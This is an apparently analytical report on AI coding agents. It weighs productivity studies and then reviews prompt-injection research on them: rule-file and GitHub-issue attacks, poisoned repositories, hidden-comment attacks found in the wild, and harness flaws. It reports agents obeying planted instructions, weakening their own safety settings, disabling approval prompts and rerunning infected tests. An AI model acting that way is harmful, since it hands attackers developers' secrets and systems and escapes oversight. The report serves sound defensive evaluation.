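In ordinary work, switching between similar models seems to have made much less difference, at least on the available measures. On June 12, 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Fable 5 for 19 days. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 developers who had used Fable 5 with 8,908 who had used Claude Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. After the cutoff, most of the first group's work moved to Opus 4.8. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged (added to the project's main code) within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with an interval from a 1.4-point fall to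 a 4.3-point rise. Hua also found no rise in this share when other developers upgraded to new Claude models.

The title of Hua's paper overstates this evidence. Before they got the model, the Fable 5 users were already merging almost 93% of their pull requests within a week, so the rate had little room to rise. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, Hua found that 95% were merged by the developer who wrote them, and that 90% had no approval from anyone else. A merge therefore often meant only that a developer had accepted their own work. A better model could have saved those developers time, or produced better code, without changing the merge rate.

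### More code, but little more finished work

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, looked at whether AI developer tools help companies produce better software or produce it sooner. They used about 300 million work records from 718 firms, covering January 2021 to March 2026. The records came from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, and include code, reviews, meetings and entries in Jira, a program many companies use to organise their work.

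Chen and Stratton estimated the effect of AI tools by comparing firms that adopted them at different times. Suppose one firm adopts agents in March and a similar firm waits until September. If pull requests rise by 25% at the first firm between March and August, and by 5% at the second, the method attributes the 20-point difference to the agents. Comparing changes over the same months removes the influence of lasting differences between the firms, such as size, and of anything that affects both, such as summer holidays.

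The method assumes that both firms would have followed similar paths without the agents. Chen and Stratton argue that adoption dates depend heavily on how long a firm's security checks, legal approval and small trials take, which should have little to do with how fast the firm is growing. That is plausible, but some firms may buy agents just as they begin a major project. The project's extra code would then make the agents look more productive than they were.

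With that caveat, the contrast between code and finished work is clear:

| Outcome | After adopting coding assistants | After adopting coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | 12% more, not statistically significant | 30% more |
| Commits | 9% more | 20% more |
| Pull requests | 5% more, not statistically significant | 23% more |
| Jira issues resolved | No significant change | No significant change |
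| Larger projects or features completed | No significant change | No significant change |

A Jira issue counts as resolved once the code is in use, so the number of resolved issues reflects what customers receive much better than the number of lines of code does. The estimated effects on finished work were slightly positive, and for agents, Chen and Stratton could rule out an increase of more than 12%. A smaller increase is still possible, and even a 5% rise in what a firm delivers could easily be worth the price of the tool. They also checked whether firms were resolving the same number of issues but taking on harder ones, using machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue. The average predicted time did not change.

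Code review seems to explain much of the gap. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. If a team can review 100 pull requests a week and agents raise submissions from 100 to 123, the extra 23 join a queue. If more of them also need a second round, the team may finish fewer than 100. GitLab described this queue when it launched its agent platform.

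Reviewers often have good reason to send an agent's code back. METR's *Notas de investigación*, a Spanish-language index of its research notes, summarises a March 2026 study of agents' solutions to a standard set of programming problems. The projects' maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the automatic tests. Reviewing less carefully would shorten the queue, but it would also let more faults through and weaken one of a company's main defences against a manipulated agent.

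Chen and Stratton received funding from a Harvard programme, Schmidt Sciences and a fellowship from the payments company Stripe. Jellyfish checked the paper for confidential information but did not review its scientific content. Firms that pay to track their engineers may not be typical. The data also end before Fable 5's release, so the results may not hold for newer agents.

A separate study found larger gains, which also shrank between writing code and releasing it. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found increases of up to 180% in coding activity among developers using AI tools. The same developers produced only 50% more projects and 30% more releases than developers without AI. More apps reached the popular app stores, but downloads and user reviews did not rise to match. The gains may be larger than those Chen and Stratton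 found partly because Chen and Stratton measured whole firms, including employees who rarely or never used the tools.

A large increase in code can still reflect a large increase in useful work. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. Others at METR disagree, and Kwa's argument depends on the new code being as good and as concise as the old. Even then, Kwa does not treat eight times the code as eight times the research, because writing code is only part of a researcher's job. The same caution applies to Anthropic's claim about pull requests in auto mode.

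### What developers believe they save

Survey results on time savings vary widely. Atlassian, which makes Jira, surveys developers every year. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that the share of Atlassian's respondents who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% in 2025 to 26% in 2026. Only 28% reported noticeably less friction than before AI. Engineering leaders reported spending more time than developers did on managing and correcting AI output.

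The tools probably didn't get so much worse in a year. Developers may have become used to them and now compare this year's tools with last year's, or they may now count time spent checking the output. The survey results don't show which explanation is right. METR got more favourable answers to a different question in a separate survey of 349 technical workers, published in May 2026. The typical respondent thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, though METR said there were reasons to doubt the size of this effect.

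People can also overstate a saving even when they remember their work accurately. Suppose a developer uses an agent to build a chart of test results in one hour instead of ten by hand. The developer has saved nine hours only if they would have built the chart anyway. Otherwise, they have spent an extra hour and gained a chart, which may or may not be worth it. METR similarly distinguishes between AI's effects on old tasks, on new tasks and on the value of the work, and notes that these can differ substantially.

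A buyer can't correct self-reports by applying a standard discount, because the errors go in both directions. METR's participants thought they had saved time when they had lost it, but participants in the Copilot experiment estimated an average gain of 35%, less than the measured gain. Peng and colleagues also found that programmers who had used Copilot gave the same average estimate as those who had only watched a one-minute video about it. Using the tool for an hour or so had apparently added little to what people already expected.

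*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed studies of coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity or related outcomes, of which a single study typically used five. Findings based on people's opinions were largely positive, while objective measurements and statistically tested results included substantially more neutral and negative findings. Some of this gap may be real benefit that timing tasks doesn't capture, such as less tiring work, and some studies may have been too small to detect a modest saving. But a vendor that relies on a satisfaction survey is using the kind of evidence most likely to favour its product.

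### What would make a tool essential?

Many developers now dislike working without AI. One of METR's participants compared it to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber. Developers turned down paid work on projects of their own choosing because they would have had to do half of it without AI, and Microsoft had to end its Copilot trial early because the comparison group wanted access. This behavior is real evidence that developers value the tools.

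Developers' refusal to give up AI tools doesn't measure how much time the tools save. The developers in METR's first trial believed AI was saving them time while it was slowing them down, and someone with that belief could refuse to give up the tools as firmly as someone who was saving hours. Habit may have the same effect. A developer who has spent a year directing agents may find writing code by hand slow partly because they are out of practice. An employer may still have good reasons to provide a tool that its developers like, such as making the work less tedious or keeping staff from leaving, but these aren't the reasons vendors usually give.

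For a company, "essential" should mean that it could not do its work or keep up with its competitors without the tool. The most direct test is to take the tool away and see what happens. The suspension of Fable 5 was close to such a test for one model. Hua found that the model's users opened an average of 4.8 pull requests per day before its release and 5.0 during the suspension. When access returned, they named Fable 5 in only 27% of their pull requests, compared with 82% in the few days before the suspension. Fable 5 was evidently not essential to most of them. But they had used it for only three days and had a good substitute, so this doesn't show what would happen if a company lost AI altogether.

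A company that could no longer compete without AI might still not need a particular vendor's agent, as Nuro's work on its own substitute for auto mode suggests. It also might not need to give that agent access to everything.

There is also little evidence yet that a company needs any AI tools to keep up. Among the firms that Chen and Stratton studied, agents increased the amount of finished work by at most about 12% up to March 2026. A gain close to 12% could still matter in a competitive market, and the gain may have grown as models improved and firms found ways to speed up review. None of the studies above compares the agents of late 2026 with working without AI, so we can't tell from them whether companies now need these tools.

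A tool can also become essential because a company has adopted it. If agents write more code than the staff can read, the company may eventually be unable to maintain its own software without the agents. A customer could then say truthfully that it can't do without the tool, even if the tool never saved it any time. This dependence is a drawback, and it would leave the customer in a weak position if researchers later found a serious security flaw.

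## How often do the tools obey an attacker when outsiders measure it?

Vendors warn that no agent is immune to manipulation, but they rarely say how often manipulation works. Outside researchers have tested this by planting hostile material in a software project, giving a coding agent an ordinary task in that project, and counting how often the attack succeeds. Published attack success rates for well-known agents range from below 7% to above 80%. Much of that range comes from differences between the tests, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing how the test was designed.

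### AIShellJack, the 2025 baseline

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran an early large test of this kind in *Your AI, My Shell*. They built a program called AIShellJack to test Cursor 1.2.2 and GitHub Copilot in version 1.102 of Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor. They wrote 314 malicious instructions covering 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what real attackers do to computer systems. The techniques include searching for passwords, creating user accounts and sending files out.

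The researchers put each instruction in a coding rule file, which tells an agent how a project's code should look. Developers often download such files from strangers. AIShellJack then opened a real project, asked the agent to reorganise the code according to the rules, and recorded the commands the agent ran. Both editors had automatic approval switched on, so nobody could refuse a command.

Liu and colleagues compared five combinations of editor and model on the same project:

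| Editor | Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Chosen automatically by Cursor | 83.4% |
| Cursor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Cursor | Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% |
| GitHub Copilot | Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% |
| GitHub Copilot | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

Results were similar on four other projects when Cursor chose the model automatically, with rates from 66.9% to 84.1% across all five. Gemini was easier to manipulate than Claude in Cursor but harder to manipulate in Copilot, so neither model was safer in both editors. The researchers ran each attack only once per combination, but Gemini's rates in the two editors differed by more than 35 points, which is far too much to be chance.

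AIShellJack counted an attack as successful if the agent ran a command that matched the attacker's aim, even if the command did not finish the job. Two researchers checked 339 results by hand and found that the program scoring the attacks had identified successful ones with 99.1% accuracy, and that 89.6% of the successful attacks had run to completion. If that share holds for the 83.4% figure, about 75% of the attacks did everything the attacker wanted. The rate also combines very different harms. Agents obeyed 91% of the instructions to look around the system, which they often do anyway, but only 56% of the instructions to send data out.

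Two features of the design made the agents easier to attack. Their actions were approved automatically, a setting that many developers use but others don't, and the malicious instructions were in a rule file, which exists to give the agent instructions. Obeying a malicious rule file is still an error about which source to trust, but obeying instructions in a stranger's bug report would be more surprising.

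However, Liu and colleagues made no serious effort to disguise their attacks, whereas a determined attacker would. They also found that limits on running commands offer only partial protection. In a further test, they told Cursor to write the attacker's actions into the project's code, and 277 of 314 attempts produced potentially malicious code.

The wording of the planted text strongly affected whether attacks worked. The researchers presented 20 of the attacks in five different ways, and the number that succeeded ranged from none to 19. Changing the developer's request made much less difference, with 15 to 19 attacks succeeding. A team that happened to choose the weakest presentation could have tested the same version of Cursor and reported that it resisted all 20 attacks.

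### Malicious bug reports in 2026

Issues on public projects are more open to attackers than rule files. *IssueTrojanBench* (Singh, Yang and Chen, 2026) tested this route on Codex Desktop, Cursor and Claude Code, using 696 malicious variants of six genuine issues from two Python projects. The variants put the attacker's request in the issue itself, a comment, a linked web page or an attached PDF. Promptfoo's *Malicious GitHub Issue Injection Against Coding Agents* reports that the agents carried out the unsafe action in 2,776 of 4,176 runs, or 66.5%.

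*IssueTrojanBench* (2026), a post on Daniel Vaughan's blog, gives results by type of attack. Agents tried to install a fake software package in 96.6% of attempts and weakened their own safety settings in 84.7%. In 59.8%, they created a hidden script that would run again later, and in 24.9%, they created a program designed to overload the computer.

The products' results differ because they ran different models. GPT-5.3 Codex obeyed 84.8% of the attacks, GPT-5.4 obeyed 73.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 obeyed 41.1%, with no difference between products that ran the same model. Codex Desktop's 79.2% is the average of the two OpenAI models, Cursor's 66.5% is the average of all three models, and Claude Code's 41.1% is Sonnet's alone. A later post on Daniel Vaughan's blog lists different pairings of products and models, but those pairings can't produce the published averages. The study therefore gives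 no reason to think that Claude Code is a safer harness than Cursor.

It's also odd for a model to score the same to a tenth of a percentage point in different products. This probably happened because variants of the same attack nearly always had the same outcome. Translating the malicious text into French, putting it in capitals or changing the font made no difference. Five of the six delivery routes succeeded exactly 72.2% of the time, and the sixth, text attached to images, succeeded 16.7% of the time. The 4,176 runs therefore contain far fewer independent tests, and a new set of issues could give quite different percentages. Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI systems, points out that the study used a single request from the developer and says the study does not establish "an intrinsic vendor ranking".

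The other 1,400 attacks in the study failed, 82.9% because the model explicitly refused and 17.1% because it treated the source of the text as untrusted. The products' sandboxes and approval rules stopped none. A sandbox's protection depends on its settings, so this result doesn't show that sandboxes are useless. For example, an agent without network access, the default for Codex, can't download a malicious package even if it follows an instruction to do so.

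Sonnet 4.6 blocked every attempt to plant a hidden script or overload the computer, but it accepted 83.3% of the fake packages. Installing a malicious package can look like routine work, as Willison had warned about auto mode.

### The same model in different harnesses

In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied how a developer's own choices affect the risk. For their benchmark, CIPR ("Coding In Poisoned Repos"), they took 20 real projects and planted code in each that would send a file to the attacker. They then asked agents to set up the project, run its tests, fix a bug or add a feature, and varied the wording of the request using styles found in more than 600 real prompts from social media.

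In CIPR, the attacker plants working code, whereas the tests above use text that tries to persuade the model. A person who ran the infected tests would be attacked too. CIPR therefore measures whether an agent runs the code before noticing that something is wrong, and a comparison with human developers would have been useful.

The main experiment used GPT-5.4 in Codex, with full freedom to run commands. The attack succeeded in 45.5% of runs when the user asked for tests, 24.9% for project set-up, 14.8% for a new feature and 8.6% for a bug fix. The agent warned the user in 34.9% of set-up runs but only 9.4% of test runs. In one project, it inspected a set-up file and spotted the malicious part. But when asked to run the tests, it treated an infected test file as something to execute, and kept repairing and rerunning the tests without comment.

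The wording of the request had a smaller effect. The attack succeeded in 25.8% of runs with a plain request, 26.5% with a careless request full of typing errors, and 20.5% with a very short one. Only the very short request had a statistically significant difference from the plain one. Zhu and colleagues offer two incompatible explanations for this drop. One is that the agent explored more and found the malicious files, and the other is that it did less and never reached them. Their worked example supports the second, because the agent took 37 actions instead of 52 and stopped before it ran the infected tests. Writing vaguer requests is therefore not a useful defence.

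The harness made a much larger difference. With a plain request to run the tests, the attack worked on GPT-5.4 in 51.3% of runs under Codex and 11.8% under OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. Each figure comes from 40 runs or fewer, but the pattern holds across all four styles of request. In total, the attack succeeded in 71 of 159 runs under Codex and 21 of 160 under OpenCode. The paper's tables give slightly different numbers of OpenCode runs, but the difference is too small to matter.

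This shows that a model's name isn't enough to predict how a product will behave, but it doesn't show that OpenCode has better defences. An agent that gives up early will run less malicious code, as Codex did after a very short request. One of the paper's tables suggests that OpenCode completed fewer tasks than Codex, 20.6% against 36.8%, but another table gives Codex's completion rate in the same setting as 64.3%. The first table also shows Claude Code completing none of its 610 runs, which is more likely to be a scoring error than a fact about the product. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 had an attack success rate of only 6.6% in those runs, but that would be weak evidence of good defences if it really finished nothing.

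Liu and colleagues also found large differences between harnesses, whereas the IssueTrojanBench results show none. The type of attack may explain this. In IssueTrojanBench, the developer asks the agent to deal with an issue that contains the malicious request, so the outcome depends almost entirely on the model's judgement. In CIPR, the agent must run an infected file for the attack to work, and that depends on which files the harness leads it to open and how long it keeps trying. Neither team tested this explanation.

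Zhu and colleagues also gave the agent written security rules, such as a ban on running unverified code. The rules raised the share of runs with a warning from 10.5% to 14.8%, but the attack success rate barely changed, from 22.6% to 22.3%. The warning often came after the code had run. A buyer should therefore check whether an agent that flags an attack also stops it.

### How the project itself affects the result

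The code that an agent works on can change the result too. Day, Yadlapalli and colleagues (2026), in *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants*, tested this at the bank Capital One by running OpenCode with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, on 100 open-source projects. In the main experiment, they asked the agent to explain each project after planting an instruction to run a script in the project's introductory file. The script only printed two markers, which would prove that the agent had obeyed.

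Day and colleagues split the attack success rate into two parts. The first is the share of sessions in which the agent opens the infected file, and the second is the share of those sessions in which it then obeys. Multiplying them gives the overall rate. A coding agent had scored each project from 1 to 10 for modularity, or how cleanly its code divides into separate parts:

| Projects | Opened the file | Obeyed after opening it | Attack success rate |
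|---|---|---|---|
| Least modular (scores 1–2) | 92.1% | 47.6% | 44.0% |
| Middle (scores 3–4) | 90.1% | 38.0% | 34.4% |
| Most modular (scores 5–7) | 86.0% | 30.6% | 26.5% |

The agent nearly always opened the file, so most of the difference comes from how often it obeyed. It's less clear that modularity caused the difference, because the scores for dividing code into parts and for having tests did not predict the result, while the score for using configuration files predicted it best. Success rates also varied by a factor of 2.3 between programming languages. Tidy projects may differ from untidy ones in some other way that affects the model, and testing this by rewriting a company's code to make it more modular would be expensive.

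A written rule helped much more here than it did in CIPR. Day and colleagues added a file instructing the agent not to run scripts it found in the project, and the attack success rate fell from 25.7% to 10.2%. The rule probably worked so well because it banned exactly what the attacker wanted, but it would also get in the way of a developer who wanted the agent to run the project's tests.

### Resistance, useful work and false alarms

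An agent can resist every attack by refusing to do anything, so a resistance score should be read alongside a measure of useful work. UK Government BEIS's *CodeIPI*, a benchmark for coding agents, pairs a real bug with an attack planted in an issue, a code comment or an introductory file. It scores whether the agent fixed the bug, whether it detected the attack and whether it resisted it.

In an invented example, one agent resists all 100 attacks but fixes only 10 bugs, while another resists 90 attacks and fixes 80 bugs. The first agent has the better security score, but few companies would pay for it. CodeIPI's three scores also separate an agent that noticed the attack from one that missed it and avoided harm by luck. The lucky agent may fail when the attacker moves the text or the developer asks for something else. *RepoGuardBench*, which tests models that run on a developer's own computer,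 likewise measures successful repairs and resistance together.

Detection scores also need a count of false alarms on clean tasks, which Anthropic's study of auto mode did not include. Suppose one task in a thousand contains an attack, and an agent detects 90% of attacks but wrongly flags 5% of clean tasks. In 10,000 tasks, it will flag 9 attacks and about 500 clean tasks. Developers who see more than fifty false alarms for each real one will soon stop reading the alerts.

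### Why the rates cannot be ranked

It is tempting to line up the published rates and pick the product with the lowest. But the same combination of product and model can get very different results. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 obeyed 41.1% of the attacks in IssueTrojanBench, but the attack succeeded in only 6.6% of its CIPR runs. For GPT-5.4 in Codex products, the figures are 73.6% and 22.6%. The agents did not become several times safer between the two studies. The studies asked different questions:

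| Test | What the attacker plants | What the user asks for | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIShellJack | Instructions in a coding rule file | Reorganise the code | The agent runs a matching command, even if it doesn't finish |
| IssueTrojanBench | Instructions in an issue or in material linked to it | Resolve the issue | The agent carries out the unsafe action |
| CIPR | Malicious code in set-up or test files | Set up, test or change the project | The attacker's server receives the target file |
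| Capital One study | An instruction in a file in the project | Explain the project | The agent runs a harmless script |

The overall rate also depends on the mix of attacks. In IssueTrojanBench, it is the plain average of the rates for four types of attack. If Singh and colleagues had left out the attempts to overload the computer, which models usually refused, the average would have been 80.4% instead of 66.5%, even with identical agent behavior. A vendor could similarly lower its own rate by adding attacks that its product already blocks.

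Small details can have a similar effect. In two experiments on the same ten projects, Day and colleagues planted a plain instruction in the introductory file. It succeeded in 25.7% of sessions in one experiment and in fewer than 8% in the other.

Comparisons within a single study are more informative because every product faces the same attacks. AIShellJack is decent evidence that Copilot was harder to manipulate through a rule file than Cursor was in mid-2025. But vendors have replaced those versions and models many times since, so it is weak evidence of which is safer in late 2026.

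*Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, a 2026 review of 78 studies by Maloyan and Namiot, reports that attacks adapted to the defence succeed more than 85% of the time. The review did not replicate any of the experiments, so the figure combines whatever products, attacks and definitions of success the original researchers chose. It supports the view that adaptive attacks often beat published defences, but it is not an estimate of how often a current coding agent will obey an attacker.

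### Software flaws that need no persuasion

Most of these tests measure whether an attacker can manipulate a model into requesting a harmful action that the harness then performs. A harness can also contain ordinary software flaws, which an attacker can exploit no matter how the model behaves. Manipulation works some of the time and has no known complete fix, while an exploit for a software flaw usually works reliably on the affected versions until the vendor repairs it.

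*How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists many such flaws. One in Claude Code (CVE-2025-65099) let a malicious project run code without any request or approval from the developer, before the dialog asking whether to trust the project appeared. Versions of Cursor before 2.3 ran some commands that were not on the user's approved list, even if the list was empty. Codex and the code editor Zed had related flaws, some of which also took effect before any warning appeared.

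Researchers at the Black Hat security conference showed that issues and files on GitHub could compromise three vendors' coding agents, Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and Codex, when companies ran them in their automated systems for building and testing software. *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD*, by PointGuard AI, which sells AI security products, summarises the findings. Gemini CLI ran code before its sandbox had started, which is purely a software flaw. Claude Code leaked data through an internet address on its approved list. Codex carried the attacker's instructions from one stage of its work to the next. According to PointGuard AI, nobody had confirmed widespread use of these attacks when the researchers disclosed them.

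Some attacks combine the two problems. In GitHub Copilot, for example, hidden text could get the model to change a setting so that commands no longer needed approval. The model failed first by following the text, but the harness should never have let it change that setting. The GitLab Duo leak was similar, since it required both a model that followed the attacker's instructions and a chat window that displayed unsafe content.

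Benchmarks of the model's behaviour usually miss flaws like these. An agent could refuse all 696 malicious issues and still run an attacker's code when it opens a project. Permission prompts don't help if the code runs before the first prompt appears.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

Laboratory tests measure how agents respond to attacks, but not how often agents encounter them. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026), who work for the security company Radware, searched about 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for text that the site hides from people but passes to AI agents. They used AI models to narrow the results, then reviewed the remaining 5,251 items by hand.

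Nakibly and Babo found 2,281 items with hidden text meant for AI agents, but only 43 were attacks, or about one in every 3.3 million items searched. In two thirds of the cases, a project was using hidden notes to coordinate its own agents. Other projects used them to tell outsiders' agents what not to touch, or to set the language of an AI reviewer's comments. They also found attacks in the introductory files of four of the two million most popular projects.

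The search produced mostly false alarms. Before the manual review, the AI models had labelled 1,019 of the remaining items as attacks, but only 32 of those were real. The models had put the other 11 attacks in a different category. A company that scans its issues automatically could also get many false alarms.

The attacks were rare but targeted. Nineteen of the 43 were in projects owned by Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic, and 24 addressed a specific agent that the project used to sort issues, review code or run automated jobs. Nine named the agent's internal tools or output fields, so the attacker had evidently studied how the project used it. Nineteen were attempts to steal secrets such as access keys, 16 to use the agent for some other task, and 8 to make it give a false verdict. One in 3.3 million is therefore a poor estimate of the risk to a prominent project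 that lets an agent read every new issue.

In July 2026, for example, somebody filed what looked like an ordinary bug report on Google's Gemini CLI project. Hidden text in the report instructed the project's duplicate-checking agent to expose one of the project's access keys. Nakibly and Babo document the attempt but do not report that the key was stolen. To test whether such attacks could have worked, they replayed all 43 attacks offline against five models, and one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. No attack succeeded when the researchers removed the hidden comments before the model read the text. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent already uses this simple defence.

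Security researchers may have carried out some of the 43 attacks. Six sent data to services that researchers often use to prove an attack works, and several of the targeted projects pay for reports of flaws. Nakibly and Babo still counted the six as attacks because those services can receive real secrets.

The true number of attacks is probably higher, because the search excluded attacks in visible text and covered only part of GitHub's comments. It also didn't cover other places where attackers can leave instructions, such as public collections of "skills", which are files an agent reads to learn how to do a particular job. Liu and colleagues cite a scan of 3,984 skills by the security company Snyk, which found critical security problems in 13.4% of them. Not all of these were deliberate attacks, but 91% of the skills Snyk confirmed as malicious combined prompt injection with conventional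 malware.

Attackers can also tamper with the product itself. In July 2025, an outsider got malicious instructions into an official release of Amazon's Q Developer extension for Visual Studio Code. The instructions told the agent to delete users' files and their resources on Amazon's cloud. Amazon withdrew the release and said no customers had suffered damage, because an error in the attacker's code had stopped it from running.

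## What does a reported attack success rate of zero prove?

In August 2026, Anthropic reported an attack success rate of zero for three Claude models in Claude Code's auto mode, where automatic checks replace permission prompts. Each model faced 720 indirect prompt injection attempts. The overall rates in the outside tests of coding agents were well above zero. Willison, who had predicted a disaster with coding agents in 2026, wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem but wanted "more independent confirmation".

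A zero may mean that an agent is very hard to manipulate, or that the test was too small or too easy to catch the agent failing. To tell the difference, a buyer needs to know how the testers chose the attacks, how many different ones they tried, and how the same models did without the safeguard.

### The Trajectory Labs test

Anthropic commissioned the test from an outside company, Trajectory Labs. The test used 72 scenarios, each combining a user task, a planted attack and an attacker goal. The goals were serious and irreversible, such as stealing sensitive data, committing financial fraud or phishing for login details. Each model faced every scenario 10 times, for a total of 720 attempts per model.

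Anthropic had not seen the attacks in this held-out test, so it could not have tuned auto mode to pass. The attacks were optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not tested, so no model in the results faced attacks developed against it.

Trajectory Labs gave Claude Code and Codex the same custom browser connection. This made the comparison fairer, but it left out the protections that Anthropic and OpenAI build into their own browser extensions. Anthropic therefore describes the results as a measurement of "the underlying model" and not of every safeguard a customer might have. Some tasks gave the agent web content as text, and others gave it screenshots. OpenAI's models did worse on the browser tasks, so the overall figures may be a poor guide for a team whose agent never opens a browser.

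Anthropic published percentages. The counts below follow from them, assuming that the 0.09% average covers the same three Claude models:

| Product and setting | Model | Successful attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0 of 720 for each | 0% |
| Claude Code, no approval checks | The same three | 2 of 2,160 in total | 0.09% |
| Codex, Auto-review | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 of 720 | 5.83% |
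| Codex, Full Access | GPT-5.6 Sol | 137 of 720 | 19.03% |

Auto-review is OpenAI's counterpart to auto mode, and Full Access lets Codex act without such a check. The 5.83% figure applies to Codex 0.144.5, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review about a week before Anthropic's announcement. The models also ran at different settings for how long they reason before acting, "max" for GPT-5.6 Sol and "high" for the Claude models. Anthropic chose "max" to test the OpenAI model at its best, but nobody knows whether the extra reasoning helped.

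### How high could the true rate be?

A product that resisted every attack in a test may still fail sometimes. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. Each attempt then fails with probability 1 − p, and all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n. If the true success rate were 1%, an agent would resist all 720 attempts only 0.07% of the time, so a clean result would make a rate that high very hard to believe. If the true rate were 0.1%, the agent would resist all 720 about 49% of the time, so a clean result can't rule out that rate.

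Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%. They look for the rate at which an unbroken run of failures would have only a 5% chance of happening, and call it the 95% upper bound. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 720 attempts, the bound is about 0.4%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick approximation, here 0.42%.

But the 720 attempts were ten repeats of each of 72 scenarios, so they were not independent. In each repeat, the agent gets the same task and the same planted text, and only the randomness in the model's output changes. An agent that recognises an attack the first time will probably recognise it the other nine times, so the repeats add little evidence about how it would handle a different attack.

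It is safer to count scenarios. With no success in any of 72 scenarios, the 95% upper bound is about 4.1%, ten times as high as before. If the 72 scenarios are a random sample of a larger collection, this means that at most about 4.1% of that collection would produce at least one success in ten attempts. The average success rate per attempt can't be higher than that, so 4.1% bounds it too, however similar the repeats are. If the repeats were partly independent, the true bound on the rate per attempt is between 0.4% and 4.1%, but there is no way to work out where from a result with no successes.

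Other results suggest that repeated attempts at the same scenario are far from independent. The system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's report on how it tested the model, includes a separate browser test with 129 scenarios and ten attempts at each. Without safeguards, 3.70% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded. If those successes had fallen at random, about 40 of the 129 scenarios would have had at least one. Only 11 did, because the attacks succeeded repeatedly in a few scenarios and never in the rest.

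Combining the results for the three Claude models doesn't help much either. That gives 2,160 attempts without a success, but all three models faced the same 72 scenarios, so the larger number includes no new attacks. The scenarios may also resemble one another. In IssueTrojanBench, for example, 696 malicious variants came from only six genuine issues. If the 72 scenarios here used only 20 different attack ideas, the upper bound on the success rate for a new idea would be about 14%. Anthropic does not say how varied the scenarios were.

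Clustering affects the Codex results as well. The 42 successful attempts under Auto-review could have come from as few as five scenarios in which most attempts succeeded, which would be weak evidence for ranking the two products. The evidence for a difference between the unprotected models is much stronger. GPT-5.6 Sol's 137 successful attacks must have come from at least 14 scenarios, while the two against the Claude models came from two at most. In another benchmark that Anthropic reports in the system card, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.0% against Opus 5. Together, these results are good evidence that the Claude models were harder to manipulate than GPT-5.6 Sol in the summer of 2026, at least with attacks that nobody had developed against either.

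### How a small rate accumulates

A rate of 0.1% sounds negligible, but an attacker may get many chances. If each exposure to an attack succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent exposures is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.1% and k = 1,000, the result is 63%.

An exposure here means the agent reads something hostile, so ordinary tasks don't count. Attacks on GitHub seem rare, so a small team working on a private project might not reach 1,000 exposures for years. A well-known project whose agent reads every new issue could reach that number because of one persistent attacker.

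The same formula gives very different results for the two upper bounds. An attacker needs about 170 exposures for an even chance of at least one success if 0.4% of attacks succeed, but only 17 if 4.1% do. The Trajectory Labs result is compatible with either rate, and also with a true rate so low that no attacker would ever get through.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but in the benchmark with 15 attempts they were not. A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, so 15 independent attempts would have given the attacker a 38% chance of success, but the measured figure was 20.0%. For Opus 5, a 0.2% rate on one attempt implies about 3% after 15, and the measured figure was 2.0%. The risk grows more slowly than the formula predicts because repeating attempts helps the attacker little in a scenario that the model handles well.

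The formula overstates the danger from someone who repeats the same attack, but an attacker who learns from each failure can succeed more often than it predicts, because p rises as they learn.

### Did auto mode make the difference?

Anthropic claimed in the heading above the zero result that auto mode reduces the risk of prompt injection. Supporting that claim requires comparing the same models with and without auto mode. The Trajectory Labs test made this comparison, but only 2 of 2,160 attempts succeeded against the unprotected models, so even a perfect safeguard could have prevented only two.

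This is a floor effect, which happens when results are already so close to the lowest possible score that there is little room to measure an improvement. Even if auto mode did nothing, there would be about a one in four chance that both successes among the 4,320 attempts fell in the half run without it. The result is therefore very weak evidence of what auto mode adds. The evidence for OpenAI's safeguard, auto-review, is stronger because GPT-5.6 Sol started from a much higher rate. Auto-review reduced successful attacks from 137 to 42, or by 69%.

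Better evidence for auto mode comes from Anthropic's browser test, because some of the models in it were easy to attack. These are the results with extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before acting:

| Model | Successful attempts without safeguards | Scenarios with a success | Successful attempts with auto mode | Scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
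| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
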